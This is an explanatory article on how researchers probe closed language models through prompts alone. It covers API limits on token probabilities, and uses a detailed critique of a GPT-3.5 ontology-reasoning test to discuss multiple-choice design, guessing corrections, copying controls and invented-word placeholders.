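# Probing closed language models through prompts alone

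## What a closed model's interface shows and what it hides

A closed language model is one whose weights and internal states outsiders cannot inspect. They can only send it text through the provider's API (application programming interface) and read the text it returns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models this way. Researchers studying what such a model has learned have to rely on prompt-only methods, which use only this text. They might replace a meaningful word with the symbol X, mask a name in a passage from a novel, or make the model choose from a fixed list. They might also write a fact into the prompt so that the model does not have to recall it, or ask follow-up questions about an earlier answer.

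Prompt-only methods substitute for direct measurement. Anyone who downloads an open model can read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. How much information a prompt-only method misses depends on what those numbers are and which of them the interface returns.

### From a question to an answer

When the model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding in an internal table. An embedding is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, that represents the token wherever it occurs.

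The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers at every position in the text, drawing on the positions before it. Each of these lists is called a hidden state. A question mark has the same embedding in every question, but dozens of layers later its hidden state differs between a question about Australia and one about Canada, because the layers have mixed in the preceding words.

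From the last hidden state the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, one for each possible next token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting with a neutral value of 1. Suppose, as an invented example that treats each city name as a single token, that "Canberra" scores 5, "Sydney" 3 and "Melbourne" 1, and that everything else is negligible. At T = 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Canberra's probability rises to about 98% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 67% at T = 2.

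The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Besides temperature, two common settings limit which tokens can be drawn. The top_k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top_p of 0.9 would keep Canberra and Sydney and drop Melbourne. The user sees only the word that was drawn, which at neutral settings is "Sydney" in roughly one run out of nine.

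### Five levels of access

A researcher who sees only the answer text can score answers against a key, compare wordings of a question and make the model choose among candidate answers. The researcher can also estimate hidden probabilities by sampling the same question many times, as Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) do in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*.

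Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually as logarithms, which the documentation calls "logprobs". A single call then gives probabilities that would otherwise have to be estimated from many samples. It also gives the answer margin, the difference between a model's scores for two possible answers. In the example, the log probabilities of Canberra and Sydney are −0.14 and −2.14. Their difference of 2 equals the difference between the raw scores because the softmax denominator cancels. The margin distinguishes a model that slightly favors Canberra from one that strongly favors it, even when both give the same answer.

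The list stops after a handful of tokens, though. If a researcher wants the probability of "Ballarat" and it is not among the top five or twenty, the interface gives only an upper bound. With the full probability distribution, the researcher can look up any token, however unlikely, and measure how spread out the probabilities are over the whole vocabulary. For closed models, Sam and colleagues had to approximate the full distribution with the top probabilities the interface returned. Researchers once inferred some of the internal dimensions of commercial models from returned probabilities, which gives providers a reason to return fewer.

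Access to hidden states allows a different kind of experiment. The simplest is the internal probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To build one for the example, a researcher would run the model on many statements like "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", store the hidden state h at the end of each, and fit weights w and a bias b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher would then test whether the same w and b separate true statements from false ones for countries not used in the fitting.

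Probing only requires reading from the model, but two other experiments also require writing into it. A trained vector prompt puts a few lists of numbers in front of the question, where embeddings would go. These vectors don't correspond to any words. An optimisation procedure adjusts them step by step until the model does a task well. This requires gradients, which describe how each small change to the vectors would alter the output. In a causal intervention, the researcher changes a hidden state during a run and observes the effect on the answer. One version, activation patching, copies a hidden state from the run on "What is the capital of Canada?" into the same place in a run on the same question about Australia. If the answer changes to Ottawa, that hidden state carried the information about the country.

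At the last level, researchers can change the weights. They can train the model further (fine-tuning), delete components, or try to rewrite a single fact and then check what else changed (model editing). Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 does not support fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

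### What the interfaces returned in late 2026

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, a caller can request the log probability of each token in the model's output, along with those of the top alternatives. Whether a model returns them depends on its "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and log probabilities from any request in which the effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so under this rule neither returns token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states this explicitly for Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", and the guide implies that they return probabilities in that mode. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November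 17, does not mention token probabilities.

Researchers who want token probabilities from the GPT-6 family have to use its cheaper models with reasoning switched off. This limits what the results show, because Terra reasons at medium effort by default, and a measurement taken with reasoning set to "none" describes the model in a setting that many of its users never use.

Requests that the documentation permits can also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models of the previous generation with reasoning off. All four returned the probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when the request asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return twenty but that its "mini" version still failed. The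 chosen token's probability alone is not enough to compute the margin between two candidate answers, such as Canberra and Sydney.

Anthropic's interface has historically returned no token probabilities, and its recent models also fix the sampling settings. Amazon's cloud service resells these models, and its page *Claude Fable 5* lists a required temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of at least 0.99, rules out top_k, and notes that the model's "thinking" is always on. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to many providers, any other temperature or top_p triggers an error in the successor, Claude Fable 5.1. Prefilling also triggers an error there. It means writing the first words of the model's answer ("The capital of Australia is") so that the next token has to be the city. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that, through that service,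 Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. An experimenter who sets the temperature to 0 to get the likeliest answer every time will receive ordinary random samples, with no warning.

A temperature fixed at 1.0 rules out exact repetition, but it is also the only setting at which the frequencies of sampled answers match the model's own probabilities.

Google has reduced access to log probabilities in its newer Gemini models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt later reported that the feature worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A reply said that this was "WAI" (working as intended)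 and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had seen the feature stop from one day to the next on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which may be worse for researchers in the middle of a study than never having had it. These reports are forum posts, and they don't show whether Gemini models after the 3.X series return log probabilities.

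A reasoning model asked for Australia's capital first writes reasoning text, perhaps noting that people often confuse the capital with Sydney, and then answers. OpenAI charges for these reasoning tokens but does not show them, as its *Reasoning models* explains; a caller can get them back only in encrypted form, to pass along with the next request. Developers can read only a summary. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff says that the older o3 model sometimes omits the summary and that organisations must verify themselves to receive one. The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is second-hand. *Add Claude Fable 5 model parameters* (brunobuddy, 2026), a contribution to a public catalogue of model settings, lists two display options for the thinking, "summarized" and "omitted".

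The hidden passage matters for prompt-only work because the answer depends on it. Write x for the question, r for a possible reasoning passage and a for the answer. Then

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Once the model has written "the capital is Canberra" in its reasoning, the probability of "Canberra" in the answer is close to 1, however uncertain the answer was earlier. A token probability taken after the reasoning measures P(a | x, r), the probability of answer a given prompt x and a single reasoning text r. Repeated sampling estimates P(a | x), the probability across all reasoning texts, but it mixes answers the model recalled immediately with answers it worked out while reasoning, and the researcher cannot separate the two without seeing r.

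### Four claims about a model

When people say that a model "knows" that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they may mean any of four things. The weakest is that the model answers correctly, which can be checked from its answers alone, given an answer key and enough trials. But a model can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice question that it fails in open form. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers also published the training data. They collected questions about events after the models' release and kept only those that three models of different sizes each failed in eleven open-form attempts. When the same questions were multiple choice, the smallest model picked the right option about 33% of the time and the largest about 44%.

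If the model knows the fact, its success shouldn't depend on the wording or the options. It should also name Canberra without a list to choose from, give the same answer to a paraphrased question, and identify the country whose capital is Canberra. A correct answer may be memorised from a copy of the test item, so it helps to know what was in the training data. Ye and colleagues could check this for OLMo 2, but outsiders can't for a closed model, because its training data is inaccessible, as are its weights. Asking the model whether it was right is also unreliable. On material from the training data, the largest OLMo 2 model judged its own answers correctly about 80% of the time or better, while the smallest did worse than a coin toss, at 28% to 34%.

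A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one because it may reflect the form of the question. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that asking a model a question can give different results from reading its probabilities.

A model may also represent a fact internally without producing it. The usual evidence for this third claim is a probe of hidden states that works on examples it was not fitted to. Ye and colleagues report such a gap for rare facts, about entities that appear exactly once in the training data. Probes separated these facts with 84% success, while the models expressed them only 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models. The thirty-point difference does not measure how many facts the model represents but fails to state, because classifying hidden states and choosing an answer are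 different tasks with different chance rates of success. The probe is also trained on labels, so its success shows only that the information is available to a trained classifier.

The fourth claim is that the model itself uses that information. A hidden state may contain a trace of "Canberra" that no later layer uses. Testing the claim requires an intervention that changes only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads, to see whether the answer changes with it. The closest equivalent in a prompt is a stated premise, such as "Suppose that the capital of Australia is Sydney". But a premise adds tokens to the input, so it can change the hidden states at every later position, in every layer.

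## Testing ChatGPT's knowledge of categories with X, Y and twenty choices

*Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test of stating premises in a prompt to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. ("PLM" is short for pretrained language model.) The researchers had spent most of the project on BERT and RoBERTa, two families of small open models, because they could read those models' embeddings and feed them invented ones. ChatGPT came out when the work was nearly finished, so they added a short test of it that used only text. Comparing the two versions of the experiment shows what researchers lose when they can use only text. GPT-3.5's scores are now outdated, but researchers still put forced-choice questions to closed models in much the same way.

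### Recalling categories and reasoning with them

Ontological knowledge is knowledge of the kinds of things there are and how they relate, such as that Lionel Messi is a soccer player and that a person is an animal. Wu and colleagues took 783 classes, or kinds of things, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They added 50 properties, or relations between two things, such as "member of sports team".

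The recall task covers five relations. The model has to name the type of an individual (such as Messi), the superclass of a class ("animal" for "person"), and the superproperty of a property, which is a broader relation it implies ("member of" for "member of sports team"). It also has to name a property's domain, the kind of thing that can have the property, and its range, the kind of thing the property links to. For "member of sports team", the domain is a person and the range is a sports team.

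Every reasoning question has the form "premise 1 and premise 2 entail the conclusion", with a gap in the conclusion for the model to fill:

"X is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore X is a particular ..."

The answer, "animal", already appears in the general premise, "Person is an animal". The other premise only introduces X. The model could answer a question about Messi using facts about him from its training data, but it has no such facts about X and has to get from "person" to "animal" some other way.

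The example uses the rule that members of a class belong to its superclass. Five more rules come from the same source, RDFS, a web standard for describing data. Two of them infer types from a relation. If X is a player at Y, the relation's domain gives the type of X and its range gives the type of Y. A third infers a broader relation from a narrower one, so if X is a player at Y, X is also a member of Y. The last two apply to chains of subclasses and subproperties. If A is a subclass of B and B is a subclass of C, then A is a subclass of C, and the same holds for subproperties. In all six rules, one general premise contains the answer and the other describes something unfamiliar.

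### The original method on BERT

BERT learned to fill gaps in text, using the words on both sides to predict those hidden by a special mask token. Cloze questions therefore suit it well.

For X, Wu and colleagues made pseudowords, which are embeddings that belong to no word. They sampled points at a fixed distance d from the embedding of the mask token:

d = α · min_t ‖z_t − z_mask‖

Here z_t is the embedding of token t, and the minimum, taken over every other token in the vocabulary, is the distance from the mask token to its nearest neighbor. They set α to 0.5. They reasoned that the mask token can appear anywhere in a sentence and stand for any word, so a point close to it should carry no particular meaning, though it may still carry some. With α at 0.5, the nearest real token is 2d away from the mask token, so by the triangle inequality a pseudoword p is at least 2d − d = d away from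 every real token. They also required any two pseudowords to be at least d apart, because the model might otherwise have confused X with Y.

BERT then scored every class as a filler for the gap. A class name of n tokens got n masks, and its score was the average log probability of its tokens:

s = (1/n) · Σ_i log p(mask_i = c_i)

Sorting the scores ranks all the candidates. Wu and colleagues summarized the rankings mainly by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank of the right answer over all questions. A right answer in first place counts as 1, and one in fourth place counts as 0.25.

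The most ambitious part was a grid of nine conditions, in which each of the two premises was stated in the prompt, remembered by the model, or absent. The prompt left out both remembered and absent premises. To distinguish them, Wu and colleagues sorted the premises by how highly BERT had ranked the right answer in the earlier recall test, then counted the better half as remembered and the worse half as absent. "Remembered" is therefore a relative term, and even a model that knew every fact would have half of them counted as absent.

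Averaged over rules and models, correct answers ranked higher when the general premise was remembered than when it was absent, and stating the premise greatly raised their rank. No condition came close to a perfect ranking.

### Three substitutions for GPT-3.5

OpenAI's interface did not accept custom embeddings, so Wu and colleagues replaced the pseudowords with the letters X and Y. They also used multiple-choice questions instead of ranking all classes. In one recall question, for instance, ChatGPT had to choose the type of Lionel Messi from 20 options, one correct and 19 drawn at random. When several answers were true, only the most specific one counted as correct.

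They also had to state the premise about X every time. Without it, GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer, which is reasonable, since "Therefore X is a particular ..." has no answer if nobody has introduced X. That left three of the nine conditions, in which the general premise was stated, remembered or absent. "Remembered" now meant that GPT-3.5 had picked the right answer from 20 options in the recall test.

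Trained vector prompts, which made a large difference on BERT, had no substitute on ChatGPT. With hand-written prompts, BERT-base-uncased ranked a correct superclass first 15.1% of the time. With three trained vectors in place of the connecting words, it did so 37.9% of the time. Part of the gain may come from learning which answers are common, since the training used ten labeled examples. Still, a low score from a written prompt can mean that the prompt was poor, and researchers cannot check this on a closed model by training a better one.

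### Correcting for guesses

Someone who picks blindly from 20 options is right 5% of the time. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/20

Multiplying by 20 gives 20a = 19k + 1, and so

k = (20a − 1)/19

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, use the general version for N options, (a − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N). Applied to the recall scores of GPT-3.5 and of BERT-base-uncased, which answered the same questions with the same options, the correction gives these percentages:

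| Relation | Questions | GPT-3.5 | Corrected | BERT | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 500 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Superclass | 500 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| Superproperty | 39 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Domain | 30 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Range | 28 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 81.2 |

Blind guessing therefore has little effect on the scores. But the formula assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among all 20 options, which is unlikely when the distractors are random. In the example about Messi, one of the wrong options is "work". A model that has learned only that Messi is a human being can eliminate most of such a list. If it narrows the list to r options before guessing, the correction becomes k = (ra − 1)/(r − 1). The value of r is unknown, but GPT-3.5's 70.2% on types would correspond to 68.6% known answers if r were 20, 60.3% if r were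 4 and 40.4% if r were 2.

A model can also score better against random distractors by habitually choosing common answers. Wu and colleagues' baseline for the original BERT test used no language model. It listed the answers from ten training examples in order of frequency, followed by everything else in random order. For domains, the top item was right 43.3% of the time, as often as BERT-base-uncased with written prompts, and the right answer was among the top five 60.0% of the time. For ranges, the figures were 10.7% and 53.6%.

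If the same list is used to answer a forced choice with 19 random distractors, the wrong classes near the top of the list will usually be missing from the options. If the distractors came evenly from all 783 classes, choosing the option ranked highest on the list would score roughly 58% on domains and 49% on ranges. GPT-3.5 was not given the ten examples, but a general bias toward classes like "person" could have a similar effect. A fair baseline for these two relations may therefore be nearer 50% than 5%. GPT-3.5's scores are well above that, but BERT's 70.0% on 30 domain questions might not be.

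### One model, two formats

The format of the recall test affects how much BERT appears to know. With hand-written prompts, BERT-base-uncased ranked a right type first among all classes 21.2% of the time. It picked the right type from 20 options 42.6% of the time, about twice as often.

The two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The 21.2% comes from 8,789 questions and counts any correct type, including very broad ones, while the 42.6% comes from a sample of 500 and counts only the most specific type. The stricter scoring should have lowered the forced-choice result, so the short list probably helped more than the doubling suggests.

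Domains and ranges allow a cleaner comparison because each question has a single right answer and both formats used the complete test set. With forced choice, the same BERT model's score rose from 43.3% to 70.0% on domains (13 to 21 of 30 questions) and from 42.9% to 82.1% on ranges (12 to 23 of 28). Its 23 right answers on ranges matched GPT-3.5's total.

### The number and difficulty of the wrong answers

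A harder test of "person" would offer "plant" and "fungus" next to "animal". In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) built similar questions from ten category systems. They asked whether one category is a type of another, and in the hard version the false candidate was a sibling of the true parent. GPT-4 answered 92.1% of the hard questions correctly for eBay's product categories, but only 65.3% for biological classification and 62.6% for language families. Guessing yes or no at random would score 50%, although the models could also answer "I don't know", which counted against their accuracy.

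Even with close distractors, a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut. Most models improved suddenly at the lowest level of the biological system, where the questions ask for the genus of a species. Sun and colleagues traced this to the species names, which include the name of the genus. A model can match *Verbascum chaixii* to *Verbascum* without knowing how the plant is classified.

*TCM-DiagCommit* (Hou and Hu, 2026) found that making the answer options similar lowered accuracy more than doubling their number. It tested five current models, including DeepSeek-v4-pro and Qwen-3.7-Plus, on 915 clinical records from traditional Chinese medicine. For each record, the models had to choose the syndrome assigned by the source database. Accuracy was 63% to 66% with ten random options, but 32% to 36% with ten similar ones, chosen because their records used similar wording. It fell to 25% to 30%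 with twenty similar options and to 15% to 22% with the full list of 148 syndromes.

Making the candidates similar, without adding more, lowered the models' scores by 30 to 33 points, and doubling the number of similar candidates lowered them by another 5 to 7. Correcting for guessing shrinks the second drop. MiniMax-M3, the best of the five, fell from 36.3% with ten similar candidates to 30.3% with twenty, or from 29.2% to 26.6% after correction, so more than half of its loss came from the lower odds of a lucky guess. The labels were at least partly predictable from the records, since a small model trained on this database reached 58.8% on the full list.

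The ChatGPT test was much easier than its twenty choices suggest, because the 19 distractors were random. The syndrome figures come from one specialized field, so they don't show how many points GPT-3.5 would have lost on everyday categories.

The number of options matters more when the distractors are hard. Lee and Son asked models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences, using 30 errors and 1,000 random lists for each error and list length. When the correct sentences were simple, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was almost 100% with 4 options and 99.0% with 100. When the correct sentences covered every difficulty, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 85.7%, and that of EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model, fell from 81.2% to 14.0%.

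Smaller increases in the number of options have had mixed effects. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compares 5 options with 11. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, but it was significant for every model on questions about short invented stories.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in open models. Accuracy fell as the number of options rose from 5 to 160. The answer margin between the right option and the best wrong one shrank, and in some cases turned negative, mostly because the right option's score dropped. Longer prompts explain only part of this. When Lin and colleagues padded the prompt with up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, Llama-3.1-8B gained about one point on average on general knowledge questions and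 lost 6.5 on medical records.

Comparing the options in small groups, or combining the answers from several shuffled orders, raised the same model's accuracy by roughly 20 points at 160 options. Both methods need only text, so they would also work on a closed model. Shuffling helps because models favor options near the top of a long list. Wu and colleagues describe no shuffling, and the one recall prompt they print lists the right answer as option (a). If they always listed the right answer first, this bias also made GPT-3.5's scores too high.

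### Stated, remembered and absent premises

The reasoning test also gave GPT-3.5 20 options per question. The columns show its accuracy in percent by the status of the general premise:

| Rule | Absent | Remembered | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain gives the type of X | 25.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Range gives the type of Y | 16.7 | 86.4 | 96.4 |
| Subproperties chain | 0.0 | 71.5 | 94.9 |
| Narrow relation implies broad one | 0.0 | 77.7 | 96.9 |
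| Members belong to the superclass | 19.0 | 91.9 | 97.4 |
| Subclasses chain | 20.8 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Average | 13.5 | 82.8 | 97.1 |

After correction for guessing, the averages are 8.9%, 81.9% and 96.9%. BERT-base-uncased scored 88.2% with the premise stated (87.6% corrected). Wu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a strong ability to understand ontological knowledge and reason with it.

The 97.1% is weak evidence for that. When the prompt contains "Person is an animal" and the options are "animal" and 19 random classes, a program can get nearly everything right by picking whichever option already occurs in the prompt, without using the meaning of "therefore". Wu and colleagues raised this doubt themselves about BERT, asking whether its gain came from reasoning or from priming, in which a word becomes more likely once it has appeared.

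There was some evidence for priming in BERT. In the rule that turns a narrow relation into a broader one, the general premise contains only a paraphrase of the answer, so exact copying fails. BERT-base-cased had a mean reciprocal rank 23% to 49% lower on this rule than on the chaining of subproperties, where the premise contains the answer word for word. RoBERTa-base did worse on the paraphrased rule in two comparisons and better in a third. GPT-3.5 shows no such drop, with 96.9% on the paraphrased rule and 94.9% on the other, so it was probably doing more than matching strings. But because the distractors are random, it could still use the paraphrase to find the only option that has much to do with the premise.

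Copying cannot explain the 82.8%, because when the model has to remember the premise, the answer appears only among the options. This makes the score the better evidence, though for a fairly modest claim. In the recall test, GPT-3.5 had to name the superclass of "person" and chose "animal". In the reasoning test, it chose "animal" again to complete "X is a person. Therefore X is a particular ...". The second question is close to a rewording of the first. A high score means that the model gives the same answer when asked about an unfamiliar member of the class, which does take a small inference.

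Some premises counted as remembered will also have been lucky guesses. If GPT-3.5 picked at random from all 20 options whenever it couldn't recall a superclass, about 1% of its correct answers were luck. If it could narrow the options to four before guessing, between 6% and 7% were.

The "absent" column is hard to interpret because it contains the items GPT-3.5 got wrong in the recall test, where its premise may well have been false rather than absent. Suppose it had chosen "plant" as the superclass of "person". Told that X is a person, it should conclude that X is a plant, and the answer key would count this valid inference as an error. The gap between 13.5% and 82.8% is thus partly due to the researchers grouping together the questions GPT-3.5 had already failed. Scoring each conclusion against the model's own earlier answer would have measured consistency in both groups.

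Several of these figures also rest on very few questions. The appendix gives no counts for GPT-3.5, but the test sizes and recall rates imply about 4 absent premises for domains, 5 for ranges and 11 for subproperties. The percentages fit such small counts, since 25.0% is one in four and 16.7% is one in six. A 95% confidence interval for one success in four runs from under 1% to about 81%. The 13.5% is an unweighted average over the six rules, so one more right answer about domains would have raised it by four percentage points. The 0.0% for chained subproperties does not show that GPT-3.5 is below chance, because random guessing would miss all 11 questions more than half the time. The results for the two subclass rules are probably more reliable, and they show the same pattern. Their premises come from the recall sample of 500, of which GPT-3.5 missed about 82.

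### Ruling out copying

Later work offers ways to separate copying from reasoning. *JustLogic* (2025) tests deduction by having a model read a paragraph and label a statement true, false or uncertain. It also tests a rule that only checks whether the statement's words occur in the paragraph. The rule scores 71.8%, because the uncertain statements come from outside the argument. *JustLogic* then rescores the language models on questions where the rule cannot help. Another control swaps the paragraphs between questions, which makes "uncertain" the right answer to every question.

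The ChatGPT test could easily have included a similar swap. The prompt could have been "X is a rose. Person is an animal. Therefore X is a particular ...", with both "plant" and "animal" among the options. A model that copies from the general premise would choose "animal".

*ImplicitHop* (2026), the closest recent counterpart to the comparison of stated and remembered premises, uses another remedy, decoys. Its questions require a chain of facts, each leading to the next. In one condition, the prompt states the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains built from the same relations. The prompt then contains 17 possible endings, so a model that copied one at random would be right about 6% of the time. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with their reasoning mode off, answered at least 94% of these questions correctly for chains of up to three facts. That is much better evidence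 of combining stated premises than GPT-3.5's 97.1%. With six facts, however, Kimi was right only 29% of the time and the other two fell to chance.

When the models had to recall the facts, they got only 37% to 64% right with two facts and at most 12% with four or more, although they knew each fact individually. GPT-3.5's 82.8% is higher only because its task was easier. It had to recall one fact and could read the other in the prompt, whereas the ImplicitHop questions required recalling two facts in a row without writing down the first. A model with its reasoning mode on can write "a person is an animal" before it answers, which turns the recalled premise into a stated one.

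The largest later test on ontologies themselves, *OntoURL* (Zhang and Meng, 2025), gave 20 open models 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies. It found the models proficient at understanding ontological knowledge but much weaker at reasoning with it.

With open models, researchers can also look for category relations in the model's internals. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) describes interventions similar to activation patching, with subjects from two different classes in place of Canada and Australia. They test whether the predicted class changes while unrelated attributes stay the same. For "instance of" (Messi and soccer player), the other attributes mostly stayed the same, even when the class failed to change. For "subclass of" (person and animal), the class changed at least as reliably as the other attributes stayed the same, which suggests that the model's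 representation of a superclass is more entangled with other information. Broad superclasses such as "food" and "biological process" were among the hardest to change cleanly. Wu and colleagues' prompts used "is a" for both relations.

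## Whether letters and invented words are free of meaning

Replacing a real name such as Messi with a letter such as X or an invented name such as Zibber keeps a model from answering from memory, but only if the model has no learned associations with the replacement.

Real words can also interfere with a model's reasoning. "All mammals live on land" and "Whales are mammals" together imply that whales live on land, but a model may reject this valid conclusion because it is false. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several studies that found the same tendency in language models. In one, models favored plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

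### How a tokenizer splits a placeholder

Experimenters mostly use three kinds of placeholder: single letters, random strings like "rcxxy", and pronounceable invented words like "flurp", which linguists call pseudowords. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the letters X and Y. They borrowed the term "pseudowords" for their sampled vectors.

The model receives letters and invented words as tokens. Most language models, and perhaps all the leading ones, build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). The procedure starts from single characters or bytes and merges the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, repeating this many thousands of times. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings stay split into several. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points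 out that the same word between spaces is always split the same way.

Language models have seen the letter X many times in training. It has its own token, with an embedding shaped by its use in algebra, X-rays, chromosomes and the name of a social network. These uses may be too varied for any one of them to dominate, but the embedding still carries some meaning.

A tokenizer usually breaks a random string into very short pieces, but it tends to break an invented word into longer ones that may also occur in real words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give examples from GPT-4o's tokenizer. It splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which gives the model a clue to the meaning because -etta is an Italian ending for small things. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a cue to meaning in Italian. Tokenization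 can also remove clues from real words. The tokenizer keeps the "gl" of "glitter", which appears in several English words for shining, but cuts "glisten" into "g" and "listen".

Models seem to treat tokens as units of meaning. Chen and colleagues cite work by David Haslett in which models overrated the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which begin with the same token. A model could likewise treat two invented names that share a token as related, even when the premises put them in separate classes.

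De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, compared types of placeholder directly. They replaced the digits and arithmetic signs in five simple additions with new symbols, gave the model the table of correspondences, and asked for the sum. Each model tried each addition ten times with each type. These are the percentages of correct sums:

| Placeholders | GPT-4o | DeepSeek r1 | DeepSeek v3 | o1 |
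|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter strings | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Words forming a statement | 82 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Words forming a request for a longer text | 60 | 60 | 94 | 100 |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40 | 40 | 88 | 94 |

In the last row, the sum 34825 + 6071 appeared as "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o never took the bait and always tried to add, but it added wrongly more than half the time. (It shares four of its five scores with DeepSeek r1, which is an odd coincidence and may be an error in the table.)

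With unrelated words in place of letter strings, GPT-4o gave two fewer correct answers out of 50 and r1 gave three fewer, and neither drop was statistically significant. The large drops came when the words combined into a request. This test is harsher than most uses of placeholders, because "answer in one word" is itself an instruction. Still, in this task, a meaningful word had little effect on accuracy as long as the words around it didn't add to its meaning.

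### Invented names in DERELAB

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) is a program that generates problems in defeasible reasoning, where a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. For example, if birds generally fly and Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we take that back when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A model can get this example right just by remembering that penguins don't fly, so DERELAB uses invented words throughout.

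Their generator writes a word letter by letter, choosing each letter according to the few before it:

P(word) = Π_i P(c_i | preceding letters, position in the word)

The generator estimates the probabilities of letter combinations from lists of nouns and adjectives, artificial syllables, and words related to the subject areas of the problems. It keeps separate statistics for the beginning, middle and end of a word, so that letter patterns typical of endings don't appear at the start. Smoothing gives combinations missing from the lists a small probability instead of zero. The generator can choose an ending that makes a word look like a noun or an adjective. A filter then removes real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable runs of consonants. The results include "Kitylu", "Deraw" and "Atool".

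Sadhu and colleagues argue that invented names have no prior meaning in any trained model, so a correct answer can only come from reasoning over the premises. "Atool" is an awkward example because it contains the word "tool" and they use it to name a kind of tool. Their filter removes real words, but not invented words that contain one. The top categories and the properties are also real words, and the program picks properties that suit the category. A model trained on no text about Zibbers will still have learned that tools are often made of metal.

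DERELAB's inheritance problems arrange categories in a hierarchy, either a single chain or a branching tree. A small problem in this style, put together from DERELAB's sentence templates, might begin with these premises:

- Tools are generally made of titanium.
- The Kitylu is a kind of tool.
- The Deraw and the Atool are kinds of Kitylu.
- The Zibber is a kind of Deraw.

The model has to say whether the Zibber is made of titanium, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". The path runs from Zibber to Deraw to Kitylu to tool, and tools are generally made of titanium, so the answer is yes. The program then adds one fact at a time and repeats the question:

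1. "The Atool is not made of titanium." The answer is still yes, because the Atool is on another branch.
2. "The Kitylu is not made of titanium." The answer becomes no. This fact blocks the path, and it beats the general rule about tools because it is more specific.
3. "The Deraw is made of titanium." The answer returns to yes, because the Deraw is closer to the Zibber than the Kitylu is.

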